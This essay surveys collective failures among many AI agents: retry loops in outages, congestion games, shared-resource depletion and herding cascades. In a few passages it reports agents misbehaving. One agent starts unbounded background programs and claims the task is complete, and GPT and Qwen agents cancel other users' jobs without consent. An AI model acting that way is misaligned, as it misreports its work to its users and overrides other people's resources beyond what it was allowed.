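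The outage also affected Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, and people who phoned companies that use it heard busy tones or silence. Redshift, a service for analysing large data sets, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but no replacements would start. Some of its customers had to wait until 4:05 am on 21 October. The support website could bypass its account-checking system if that system stopped responding. During the outage the system returned invalid answers instead, so the website locked out legitimate customers who wanted to report problems.

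### Metastable failure

In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) gave a common framework for failures that outlast their cause. In a metastable failure, a trigger overloads a system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger is gone. The lease problem fits this description because the DynamoDB outage triggered the overload, and a loop of timeouts and retries sustained it.

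Retries are the most common such loop. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. A client that gets no answer within one second tries again, up to three times, and the server divides its effort equally among all the attempts it receives. If more than 1,000 attempts arrive in a second, each gets only part of the work it needs, and all of them time out. A fault then cuts the server's capacity to 600 for one second.

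| Second | Capacity | New requests | Retries | Total attempts | Answered in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 1 (fault) | 600 | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 4 and after | 1,000 | 800 | 2,400 | 3,200 | 0 |

The one-second fault causes an outage that never ends. With the same capacity and the same 800 new requests a second, the server can answer everyone or nobody, depending on what happened earlier. Below 1,000 attempts a second, no request fails, so the loop has nothing to amplify and an engineer watching the server on a normal day would not see it.

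Reducing demand to below capacity is not enough to end the failure. With 700 new requests a second, the server still receives 2,800 attempts. With 240, attempts fall to 960 once the old retries have run out, and the server answers everyone from the fourth second. Demand can then safely return to 800. The general threshold comes from Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. Where overload only adds work, a system is safe from this kind of failure if

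normal load < capacity / greatest number of attempts per request

Here that limit is 1,000/4, or 250 requests a second. Between 250 and 1,000, the system is vulnerable, meaning it works but a large enough shock can tip it into permanent overload. With one retry instead of three, the limit rises to 500.

Companies accept this vulnerability because avoiding it is expensive. Staying below 250 would leave three-quarters of the server idle. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the operator can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache then fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

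### Whether overload is the real cause

The worked example assumes that retries make the overloaded server waste capacity on work it cannot finish before clients give up. Without some such waste, retries would not cause a lasting failure. If the server answered 1,000 attempts in full each second and rejected the rest without using any capacity, it would recover by itself, because only 800 new requests arrive each second.

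Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) focus on this interaction in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*. They simulated a server that can process 35 requests per step and receives 30, with clients that repeat any unanswered request every four steps. The system absorbed a mild surge in demand. After a more severe surge, the backlog kept growing even though demand had returned to 30, because the server was using its capacity on repeats of requests it had already served. They argue that the usual explanation describes the overload without explaining it. The client repeats a request to get its answer, and the server works through its queue. Both responses are meant to restore order, and the fault lies in how they disturb each other.

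The standard response is to turn customers away, but the researchers' explanation led them to a different repair, in which the server processes original requests before repeats. They found that this can eliminate the failure without making clients wait longer between attempts. They also describe an incident at a large gaming company in which the number of active servers kept swinging up and down. A definition based on permanent overload would exclude this incident, although the parts of the system were destabilising one another in the same way.

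Huang and colleagues studied 22 of these failures at 11 organisations and concluded that such failures caused at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the incidents they studied, and engineers directly reduced load in over 55%. They searched for published reports with signs of such loops and often had to judge from incomplete descriptions. The survey therefore shows that the pattern recurs in severe outages, but not what share of all outages it causes.

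Brooker (2021) praised the original paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers, health-care researchers and others already knew such problems well. Knowing the pattern has not made particular cases easy to find. In May 2025, five months before the AWS outage, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro et al., 2025) proposed combining mathematical models with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable. After the outage, AWS said it would add tests of the lease managers' recovery and would limit incoming work based on the length of the queue.

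### AI agents in similar loops

AI agents also retry failed steps, check repeatedly for changes and answer one another's messages, but there is still little evidence that this causes serious runaway loops. Most documented cases are flaws in code, deliberate experiments, or outages in which AI agents added to the load but the loop itself occurred in ordinary software.

An outage at GitHub, a site where developers store and build software, belongs to the last group. On 17 August 2026, a new peak in traffic overloaded equipment in one data centre, causing disruption that lasted more than seven and a half hours. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* reports that errors in Copilot, its AI coding assistant, triggered a retry loop in users' software, which engineers had to suppress before they could safely restore traffic. The newsletter Main Branch traced the loop to a bug in the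 code editor VS Code and reported that requests rose roughly tenfold, from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000.

AI agents probably helped to bring the site close to its limit. Monthly commits, which are saved changes to code, rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August. In an earlier update reposted by Enggist, GitHub said it needed capacity mainly because software development by agents was growing rapidly. In the worked example, more agents raise the normal load from 800 towards 1,000, so a smaller shock can start the loop. A conventional programming error caused the loop itself. Eleven days earlier, programs that run developers' jobs had become stuck retrying jobs that no longer existed, which GitHub (2026) described as a "self-amplifying backlog".

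Agents' own code can contain unlimited loops too. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 projects that use language model agents for loops that could repeat costly steps without an effective limit. Their tool flagged 74 loops, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects, or about 0.7% of those scanned. In one project, the program called a model again whenever the model's output included a request for another web search, and added each search result to the model's next input. The loop stopped only when the output contained no such request. The confirmed cases are flaws that could cause a runaway loop, not observed runaway loops. The scan also excluded agents that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code, so the true share could be higher.

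*Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents with access to email, files and the chat service Discord, provides a rare record of agents actually looping. The researchers were following up an incident in which two agents, Ash and Flux, seemed unable to stop answering each other. Flux's owner shut it down in a panic, and it later emerged that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes four attempts to produce a real loop:

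- Told to check its files until nothing changed, Ash waited about three minutes and stopped.
- Told to keep updating a file and watching it for changes, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the task was complete.
- Asked to compare notes with Ash, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.
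- Told to answer each other's every message with a thought and a further question, the two agents continued for at least nine days.

The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or fewer than 300 an hour, which is a trivial load. Each message produced one reply, so the loop gain was 1 and the exchange continued without growing. The same instruction would be more dangerous in a larger group. If ten agents in one channel each had to answer every message from the others, one message would produce nine replies, and those nine would produce 81 more.

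Agents differ from the programs at AWS in ways that could help or hurt. Ash and Flux each ended one potential loop without help, whereas a simple retry rule cannot detect that retrying is achieving nothing. But agents also add their own retries to those already in the software they use. If an agent tries a failing task up to four times, and each time its tool sends up to four requests, one task can produce 16 requests. The safe load for a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second then drops from 250 tasks a second to about 62.

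Some engineers want agents to run the recovery too. Boris Tane, who founded a company on this idea, argues that agents should respond first when a service fails and call a person only for problems they cannot solve. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) points out that such agents would be a new form of automatic control, built from some of the most complex software ever made. They would do work like that of the Enactors and health checks at AWS, where engineers had to override the automation before the service could recover. The agents would need to recognise when their own repairs were adding to the load.

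## Shared roads and shared resources when everyone has their own agent

The outages in the last section began with a fault. Agents can also waste a shared resource every day even when nothing has failed, because each takes the best option open to it and none has a reason to stop.

Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium: a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. The price of anarchy measures how bad:

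price of anarchy = total cost at equilibrium / lowest achievable total cost

A value of 1 means that self-interest wastes nothing, and a value of 2 means that the group pays twice what it needs to.

### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest example in 1920. Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city each morning. A wide road always takes 60 minutes. A narrow road is shorter but fills up, and takes 60 × x/1,000 minutes when x drivers use it.

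The narrow road never takes longer than 60 minutes, so nobody has a reason to choose the wide one. All 1,000 drivers take the narrow road and spend 60 minutes each. A driver who moved to the wide road would also spend 60 minutes, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose a planner sends x drivers down the narrow road and the rest down the wide one. Their total travel time is

x × 60x/1,000 + 60 × (1,000 − x)

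which is smallest when x is 500. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and half take 60, an average of 45. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3. Nobody travels for longer than before, and 500 people save half an hour.

Drivers choosing for themselves miss this outcome because each ignores the delay she causes others. When 500 cars are on the narrow road, one more driver spends 30 minutes on it and adds 0.06 minutes to each of the other 500 journeys, or another 30 minutes in total. Her choice adds 60 minutes of travel time overall, the same as if she had taken the wide road, but she considers only her own 30 minutes.

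### Braess's network

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found that a new road can slow everyone down. Suppose 4,000 drivers go from Start to End, through either town A or town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The roads from Start to B and from A to End always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so 2,000 drivers take each route and each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

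The authorities then open a link from A to B that takes almost no time. The first driver to try it goes from Start to A to B to End in about 40 minutes, and others follow. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, the road from Start to A takes only 40 minutes, so going through A is always a faster way to reach B than the 45-minute road. For the same reason, a driver at A reaches End faster by crossing to B than by taking the 45-minute road. Everyone ends up using both narrow roads, and the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody goes back to their old route, because it would take 85 minutes.

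The link could have shortened the average journey slightly, to 64.7 minutes, if 500 drivers had used it and the rest had split evenly between the old routes. The price of anarchy is therefore 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

Traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed an expressway, and closing Manhattan's 42nd Street for a day in 1990 reduced congestion nearby. These cases are some evidence for Braess's effect, but they do not isolate it, because people may also have cancelled trips or travelled another way.

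### How large the waste can get

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that the worst possible price of anarchy is 4/3 in any network where the delay on each road rises linearly with traffic. Selfish route choice can therefore waste at most a quarter of users' total travel time, however large the network.

Steeper delays remove that protection. Suppose Pigou's narrow road takes 60 × (x/1,000)^10 minutes, so that it flows freely until it is nearly full and then seizes up. Self-interested drivers still all take it and spend 60 minutes each. A planner could send 787 of them down it in under six minutes each and the rest down the wide road, for an average of about 17 minutes. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, derived exact limits for several kinds of delay:

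| How delay grows | Worst price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| In proportion to traffic | 1.33 |
| With the square of traffic | 1.63 |
| With the cube of traffic | 1.90 |
| With the tenth power of traffic | 3.5 |
| As in a simple queue, with total traffic at 90% of the smallest link's capacity | 2.1 |
| The same queue, at 99% | 5.5 |

Queues matter most for software, because wait times rise steeply as a server nears capacity. Agents that share computers may therefore waste far more than drivers who share lightly used roads.

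The limit of 4/3 also assumes that each user is a negligible part of the traffic, which isn't true of a company that routes the work of thousands of agents. *The Price of Anarchy for Selfish Ring Routing is Two* (2012) summarises earlier proofs that, with a finite number of users, the limit for delays that grow linearly with traffic rises to 2.5.

### Agents that do worse than the equilibrium

All these limits assume that the population settles at an equilibrium, and language model agents may not. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini a choice between two identical roads. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents using it. If the agents split evenly, every trip takes 60 minutes. That split is both the equilibrium and the best outcome, so the price of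 anarchy is 1.

Agents that received a daily tip naming the less crowded road averaged 64 minutes per journey. When the researchers added a one-sentence warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch, about 96% of the agents crowded onto one road and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. None of the ten populations left this pattern within 100 rounds.

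Groups of 20 people given the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. How strongly the agents locked onto one road depended on the model. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents moved in the same direction without locking in, and GPT-5.4 mini did not fully lock in when the researchers turned on its reasoning.

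An agent's choices also depend on how its owner describes past rounds to it. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had agents play a routing game on a Braess network. The agents came closer to equilibrium when they received a summary of past rounds instead of a full transcript, and when they were told how much better the best route would have been. But the equilibrium in Braess's network is the 80-minute journey, so an owner who improves her agent's choices this way may help lengthen everyone's journey.

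### Congestion clears, depletion may not

Overusing a fishery or a forest leaves less for later, while a traffic jam leaves the road just as usable the next day. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) models this lasting depletion with a game in which n agents share a stock that starts full. Each round, a restrained agent takes 1/(2n) of the stock and a greedy one takes twice that. If a fraction R of a full stock is left, the stock regrows to R + 2R(1 − R), up to the full level.

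If everyone is restrained, the group takes half and the other half grows back completely. If everyone is greedy for a single round, nothing is left to regrow and the stock is gone for good. Between these extremes, let c be the share of agents that hold back. A fraction c/2 of the stock survives each harvest, and a small remnant almost triples before the next one. Each round therefore multiplies a low stock by about 3c/2, which is below 1 when fewer than two-thirds hold back. If c stays fixed, the stock settles as follows:

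| Agents that hold back | Stock settles at | Total harvest per round, as a share of a full stock |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 86% | 48% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Two-thirds or fewer | 0 | 0 |

The first defections barely reduce the group's harvest, so they are easy to overlook. But as restraint drops from 80% to 70%, the harvest falls by almost two-thirds. In every round, a greedy agent still takes twice as much as a restrained one.

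### Hundreds of agents in social dilemmas

GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, was an early test of whether language model agents could manage a shared resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) recounts that most groups failed to preserve it. The groups were small, partly because calling a model for every decision is expensive.

Willis and colleagues avoided calling models during the games by asking each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half the prompts asked for a strategy that favoured the group and half for a selfish one. The models produced 9,216 strategies, which played 20-round games in groups of up to 256. Each player saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

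Besides the stock game, the researchers used a public goods game, in which all contributions are doubled and shared equally among the group, and a collective-risk game, in which everyone benefits if at least half contribute. They scored each group's total payoff from 0%, the lowest possible, to 100%, the highest.

Gemini's strategies managed the stock well in groups of four, even when all of them were selfish. In groups of 64, they scored only about 50% even when all of them were group-minded. Claude's and GPT's group-minded strategies did well at every group size.

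The researchers then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and instruction of anyone whose agent was earning more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the populations looked like this:

| Game | Score, groups of 4 | Score, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
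| Shared stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The rules of the public goods game help explain the drop. A player in a group of n gets back 2/n points for each point she contributes, which is half a point in a group of four but only 0.03 points in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist only of cooperators by chance, and the high earnings in those groups attract imitators.

The simulated users care only about payoff and switch models freely, with no loyalty to any of them. Their agents have two actions and cannot talk. These assumptions favour a race to the bottom, so the scores are weaker evidence of how real users would fare than of the greater fragility of large groups. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites contrary evidence from an experiment in which people who delegated a collective-risk game to artificial agents succeeded more often.

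### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together*, by Paliskara and colleagues, removes several of these restrictions. Its agents used realistic tools and could usually message one another. Across 77 scenarios and up to five models, the researchers compared a coordinator (one agent serving every user) with a team in which each user had a separate agent.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four developers needed fixes merged before a release deadline but shared one or two testing machines. In the third, a clinic was fully booked, and an urgent patient could get an appointment only if a routine patient moved. The table gives results for two Anthropic models in teams whose agents could communicate.

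| Setting and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of best achievable value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release (share of best achievable value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic (urgent patient seen in time and routine patient rebooked) | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, groups placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one member had a special request. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did.

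Greed explains little of this. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, someone almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in front of it only 47–67% of the time. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when they could not message one another, although they still shared patient notes.

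The gap is not a price of anarchy in the strict sense, because the teams were not at an equilibrium and the coordinators also often fell well short of the best outcome. Much of the loss came from miscoordination, which is easier to fix than a conflict of interest. Clearer booking instructions raised Opus 5's clinic teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's result.

A group can also score well while its agents treat individual users badly. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, and runs with this interference usually scored higher.

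### From simulations to real agents

AI agents and crawlers already compete for shared resources. Willis and colleagues mention that AI companies' crawlers, racing to download training data, knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. But *Worse Together* uses scenarios designed to create conflict over something scarce, so we can't use its failure rates to estimate how often agents will fail in ordinary use.

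More capable models do not reliably help the group. Opus 5 is the stronger of the two Anthropic models, and its teams made better use of the computing budget. But at the clinic, when patients gave all the facts in one call, Opus 5's teams succeeded only 71% of the time, compared with 85% for Sonnet 5's. Opus 5's agents often booked urgent patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, which was considerate to the routine patients but missed the deadline for the urgent ones. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) argues that sophistication can help or hurt depending on the capacity available per agent. It also cites a test in which larger models did worse, though those models are now well out of date.

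Tolls work well in theory. If Pigou's narrow road carried a charge worth 30 minutes, drivers would move to the wide road until 500 were left on the narrow one, which is the best split. Roughgarden and Tardos show more generally that users reach the best outcome by themselves if each one counts the delay she adds to others as her own. For a toll to achieve this, the authority must know how delay rises with traffic, and agents must care about the charge. Added delay can also serve as a crude toll. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012), in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, showed that adding artificial delay to one of two roads can cut the worst-case ratio of selfish to optimal total travel time from 1.33 to about 1.19.

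A quota of 500 permits would also fix Pigou's road, and a catch limit would protect the shared stock. Equal quotas are less suited to the computing budget, because they give trivial jobs as much as urgent ones. Teams also struggled to set priorities in the software release. When two fixes differed in value, coordinators merged the more valuable one first at least 97% of the time, while teams did so less than half the time.

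A shared coordinator can remove Braess's problem altogether, because the problem arises only when users choose independently (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020, *The Braess Paradox*). The users must then accept someone else's decision about whose work waits. In *Worse Together*, adding a lead agent improved computing teams of every size while users kept their own agents, but agents that meet by chance in a shared calendar or code repository have no lead.

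Agents can avoid choosing alike if something makes them different. In the server experiment described earlier, where nine agents competed for eight places, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent its own private number. The average number of jobs completed rose from 6.0 to 7.25 with one model and from 5.0 to 7.25 with another. Giving all nine agents the same number did not produce these gains. Agents running a third model, Haiku, all chose the same server whatever number they received.

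## Herding among 168,480 language model agents choosing songs

When agents choose one after another, each can treat the earlier choices as evidence. This is often sensible, because earlier agents may know something the later ones don't, but it can also lead a whole population to the wrong choice, as economists showed in two papers in 1992. Researchers have recently tested whether language model agents do the same.

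### How sensible people come to ignore what they know

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagined 100 diners choosing between two restaurants, A and B. General opinion gives A a 51% chance of being the better one. Each diner also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the diner whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second diner infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels out her own tip for B, so she follows general opinion and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip said, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. All 100 end up at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second diner had followed her own tip, the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone after her.

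*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often this goes wrong. An informational cascade begins when people's best choice is to copy those before them, whatever their own information suggests. Suppose the two restaurants are equally likely to be better, each tip is right 70% of the time, and an undecided diner tosses a coin. Suppose also that A is in fact better. The first diner goes there with probability 0.7. If she does, the second joins her when his tip agrees and tosses a coin when it doesn't, so he goes to A with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85.

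| First two diners | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5% | Everyone else chooses A |
| Both choose B | 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5% | Everyone else chooses B |
| They choose differently | 21% | The third diner starts afresh |

A third diner who sees two people in B, and whose own tip favours A, should still put the chance that B is better at about 57%. She ignores her tip, and from then on nobody's choice reveals anything new. Only about one queue in 2,500 gets through ten diners without a cascade. The share of cascades that settle on the worse restaurant is

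0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195) ≈ 24.7%

or, for tips that are right with probability p, (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

The crowd is therefore right about 75% of the time, no matter how long the queue is, which is hardly better than a single diner following one tip. If 11 diners each followed their own tip, the majority would be right 92% of the time.

Such a cascade is easy to break because it contains so little information. Even after thousands have joined, a published review slightly less reliable than one private tip can lead the next diner to take her own tip into account. When tips are right 75% of the time, a cascade is correct about 81% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that an average of ten public reports per thousand people raises this to 98%.

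### Music Lab

Real crowds are harder to study, because nobody can replay history to see whether a hit song would be a hit again. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) addressed this problem by running several histories side by side. On the study's website, Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. In one experiment the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in another the visitors in the eight worlds saw them in a list with the most downloaded at the top.

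In every world with social influence, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than when people chose independently. The most popular songs also differed from world to world. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd astray*, then deceived 12,207 participants by inverting the popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real, although the best songs eventually recovered. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalyzed Music Lab in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that download counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after trying it. This suggests how the best songs could recover, since listeners still judged the songs they tried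 for themselves.

### Thirteen models and 48 new songs

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language model agents. They used a music generator to make 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned from its training data which were popular. The agents received titles and lyrics but no audio. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. It picked four of the 48 titles, read those lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each song. Every recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent's turn.

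The researchers built 17 worlds for each of 13 models:

- one independent world, in which 1,440 agents saw no counts
- eight weak-influence worlds, in which 720 agents each saw the counts beside titles in random order
- eight strong-influence worlds, in which 720 agents each saw the counts beside titles ranked by popularity

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. The independent world showed how much a model's agents liked each song without influence from other agents, which the researchers call the song's intrinsic appeal.

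They used two main measures. Divergence shows how far popularity in an influenced world moved away from intrinsic appeal. If p is a song's share of all recommendations in the influenced world and q is its share in the independent one, then

divergence = sum over all songs of p × ln(p/q)

Divergence is zero if the shares are identical. For two songs equally popular in the independent world, divergence would be 0.37 if influence raised one song's share of recommendations to 90%. Under strong influence, divergence averaged 1.19 across the 13 models.

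Unpredictability is the difference in a song's share between two influenced worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. It averaged 2.4 percentage points under strong influence, more than the average song's share of 2.1%. The same measure was about 0.3 points between random halves of the independent worlds.

### How the agents compared with people

On average, the agents diverged about nine times as far as Music Lab's human participants under weak influence, and four times as far under strong influence. Divergence varied widely between models. Five of the 13 were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The other eight diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. With ranked lists, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, diverged more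 than eight times as far as people did.

The researchers also checked whether the first 30 agents in a world determined its outcome. The table shows correlations between two sets of shares, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Population | Final shares and intrinsic appeal: weak | Final shares and intrinsic appeal: strong | First 30 and later choices: weak | First 30 and later choices: strong |
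|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Agents that run on the same model have similar preferences, so the first 30 agents' choices would somewhat resemble later agents' choices even without influence. The gap between the two correlations is therefore more informative than the second correlation alone. The gap is small for GPT-5 and very large for Gemma 3 4B with ranked lists. In the Gemma case, later agents reproduced the first 30 agents' ranking almost exactly, even though that ranking was only weakly related to the model's preferences without influence.

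The claim that language model agents herd more than people is much better supported for models that don't reason than for models that do. The non-reasoning models' worlds were more than twice as unpredictable as the human ones. The reasoning models' worlds were only modestly more unpredictable than the human ones on average, and with ranked lists, those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more predictable. Influence also increased the concentration of recommendations on a few songs by less among reasoning models than among people.

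More capable models generally herded less. Hashemi and colleagues compared divergence with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and other skills. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weaker result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. With only 13 models, the effects of capability and reasoning are hard to separate. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, diverged less from its independent choices than DeepSeek-V3.1, which doesn't reason, despite scoring slightly lower on the index. But Claude Haiku 4.5, running without reasoning, diverged less than GPT-5 nano, a less capable reasoning model.

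### Mistakes that did not correct themselves

A misleading early lead matters less if later choices reduce it. To test whether they did, the researchers split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked whether the later half followed intrinsic appeal more closely. It did in 15 of the 16 worlds with human participants. Their correlation with intrinsic appeal rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with the random grid and from 0.58 to 0.66 with the ranked list. Some of the agents' worlds moved towards intrinsic appeal and others moved away from it, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

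The lack of correction mattered more for Gemma 3 4B's agents than for GPT-5's, which had never strayed far and so had little to correct. Hashemi and colleagues note that correction might still come after more than 720 agents. They also argue that a song's early lead makes agents more likely to read its lyrics and then judge them more favourably. If so, the agents lacked the independent second judgement that Krumme and colleagues found in people.

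The human comparison is only a rough benchmark, because people heard music, chose how many songs to try and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. People also tend to pick whatever is at the top of a list, even a random one, while most of the models barely did. Part of the human herding with ranked lists may therefore reflect position instead of popularity, which may have hidden some of the gap between people and models. Comparisons among the models are more reliable because they all did the same task. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75 but barely changed the order of the models.

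### Traders that herded too little

An experiment on investment decisions suggests the opposite. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve discussion paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave four language models a task that Cipriani and Guarino had earlier given to 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders act in turn, and each receives a private signal that correctly indicates the value 70% of the time. They can see all earlier trades and the current price. Before each turn, every trader states what she would do after a good signal and after a bad one, so the researchers can tell whether the signal affects her decision.

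The experiment has three versions. In the first, a market maker adjusts the price after each trade to fully reflect the trader's information, so copying others is never profitable. In the second, the market maker suspects that most trades are random and adjusts the price only slightly. In the third, the price stays at 50, as in the restaurant example, where a popular restaurant does not charge more. Copying can be profitable in the second and third versions.

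| Price after each trade | Followed own signal: people | Followed own signal: agents | Ignored own signal and traded: people | Ignored own signal and traded: agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts fully | 46% | 61% | 19% | 9% |
| Adjusts slightly | 51% | 97% | 12% | 0% |
| Stays at 50 | not tested on professionals | over 99% | not tested on professionals | 0% |

Most of the remaining decisions were to stay out of the market after one or both signals. All the trades in the agents' 9% went against the crowd, so even these were not herding.

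Following one's own signal, which Hansen and Lee call "rational", often meant ignoring useful evidence here. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, the agents used only their own signal to value the asset, at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. One agent with a bad signal bought at 15.52 because it valued the asset at 30, although the price was that low because four earlier traders had sold. Suppose instead that the price stays at 50, two earlier traders have bought, and the next trader gets a bad signal. If the earlier traders followed their signals, two signals were good and one was bad, so the asset has a 70% chance of being worth 100. Buying at 50 would earn 20 on average, but an agent that values the asset at 30 sells and loses 20 on average.

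These agents avoided Banerjee's problem because their trades kept revealing what they knew, but they made little use of that information. They changed their behaviour when Hansen and Lee added a prompt to tell them when herding would be the most profitable choice. In the version with slight price adjustments, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. However, a firm that tunes its agents for profit may well train them to herd.

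The agents did not always use their private signals well either. When Hansen and Lee made red mean good news and green mean bad, a quarter of all decisions went against the signal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the more advanced Claude 3.7 Sonnet was largely unaffected.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The trading task has a correct answer and a private signal of known accuracy, so an agent can calculate a value without looking at what other agents do. An agent choosing songs has nothing similar to calculate from. It must first pick four of 48 titles, and it can tell little about a song from its title, so the count beside the title may be the most useful information it has.

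The agents also saw others' choices in different forms. The count beside each song combined hundreds of decisions into one number, and the ranked list made the most popular songs even more prominent. A trading agent saw at most seven earlier trades and had to work out what they implied. Price is a less likely explanation for the difference, because although following the crowd usually costs more in a market, the trading agents did not herd even when the price stayed at 50.

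Instructions matter too. The trading agents knew they would be paid according to the asset's value, and they herded often only after the prompt told them when herding would be profitable. The song agents had no payoff and were asked only what they would recommend to others, and other people's recommendations are reasonable evidence for that. The studies also used different models, and neither varied all these features separately, so we cannot tell how much each one contributed. A test of herding on one task is therefore a poor guide to how the same agents will behave on another.

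### When agreement is the goal

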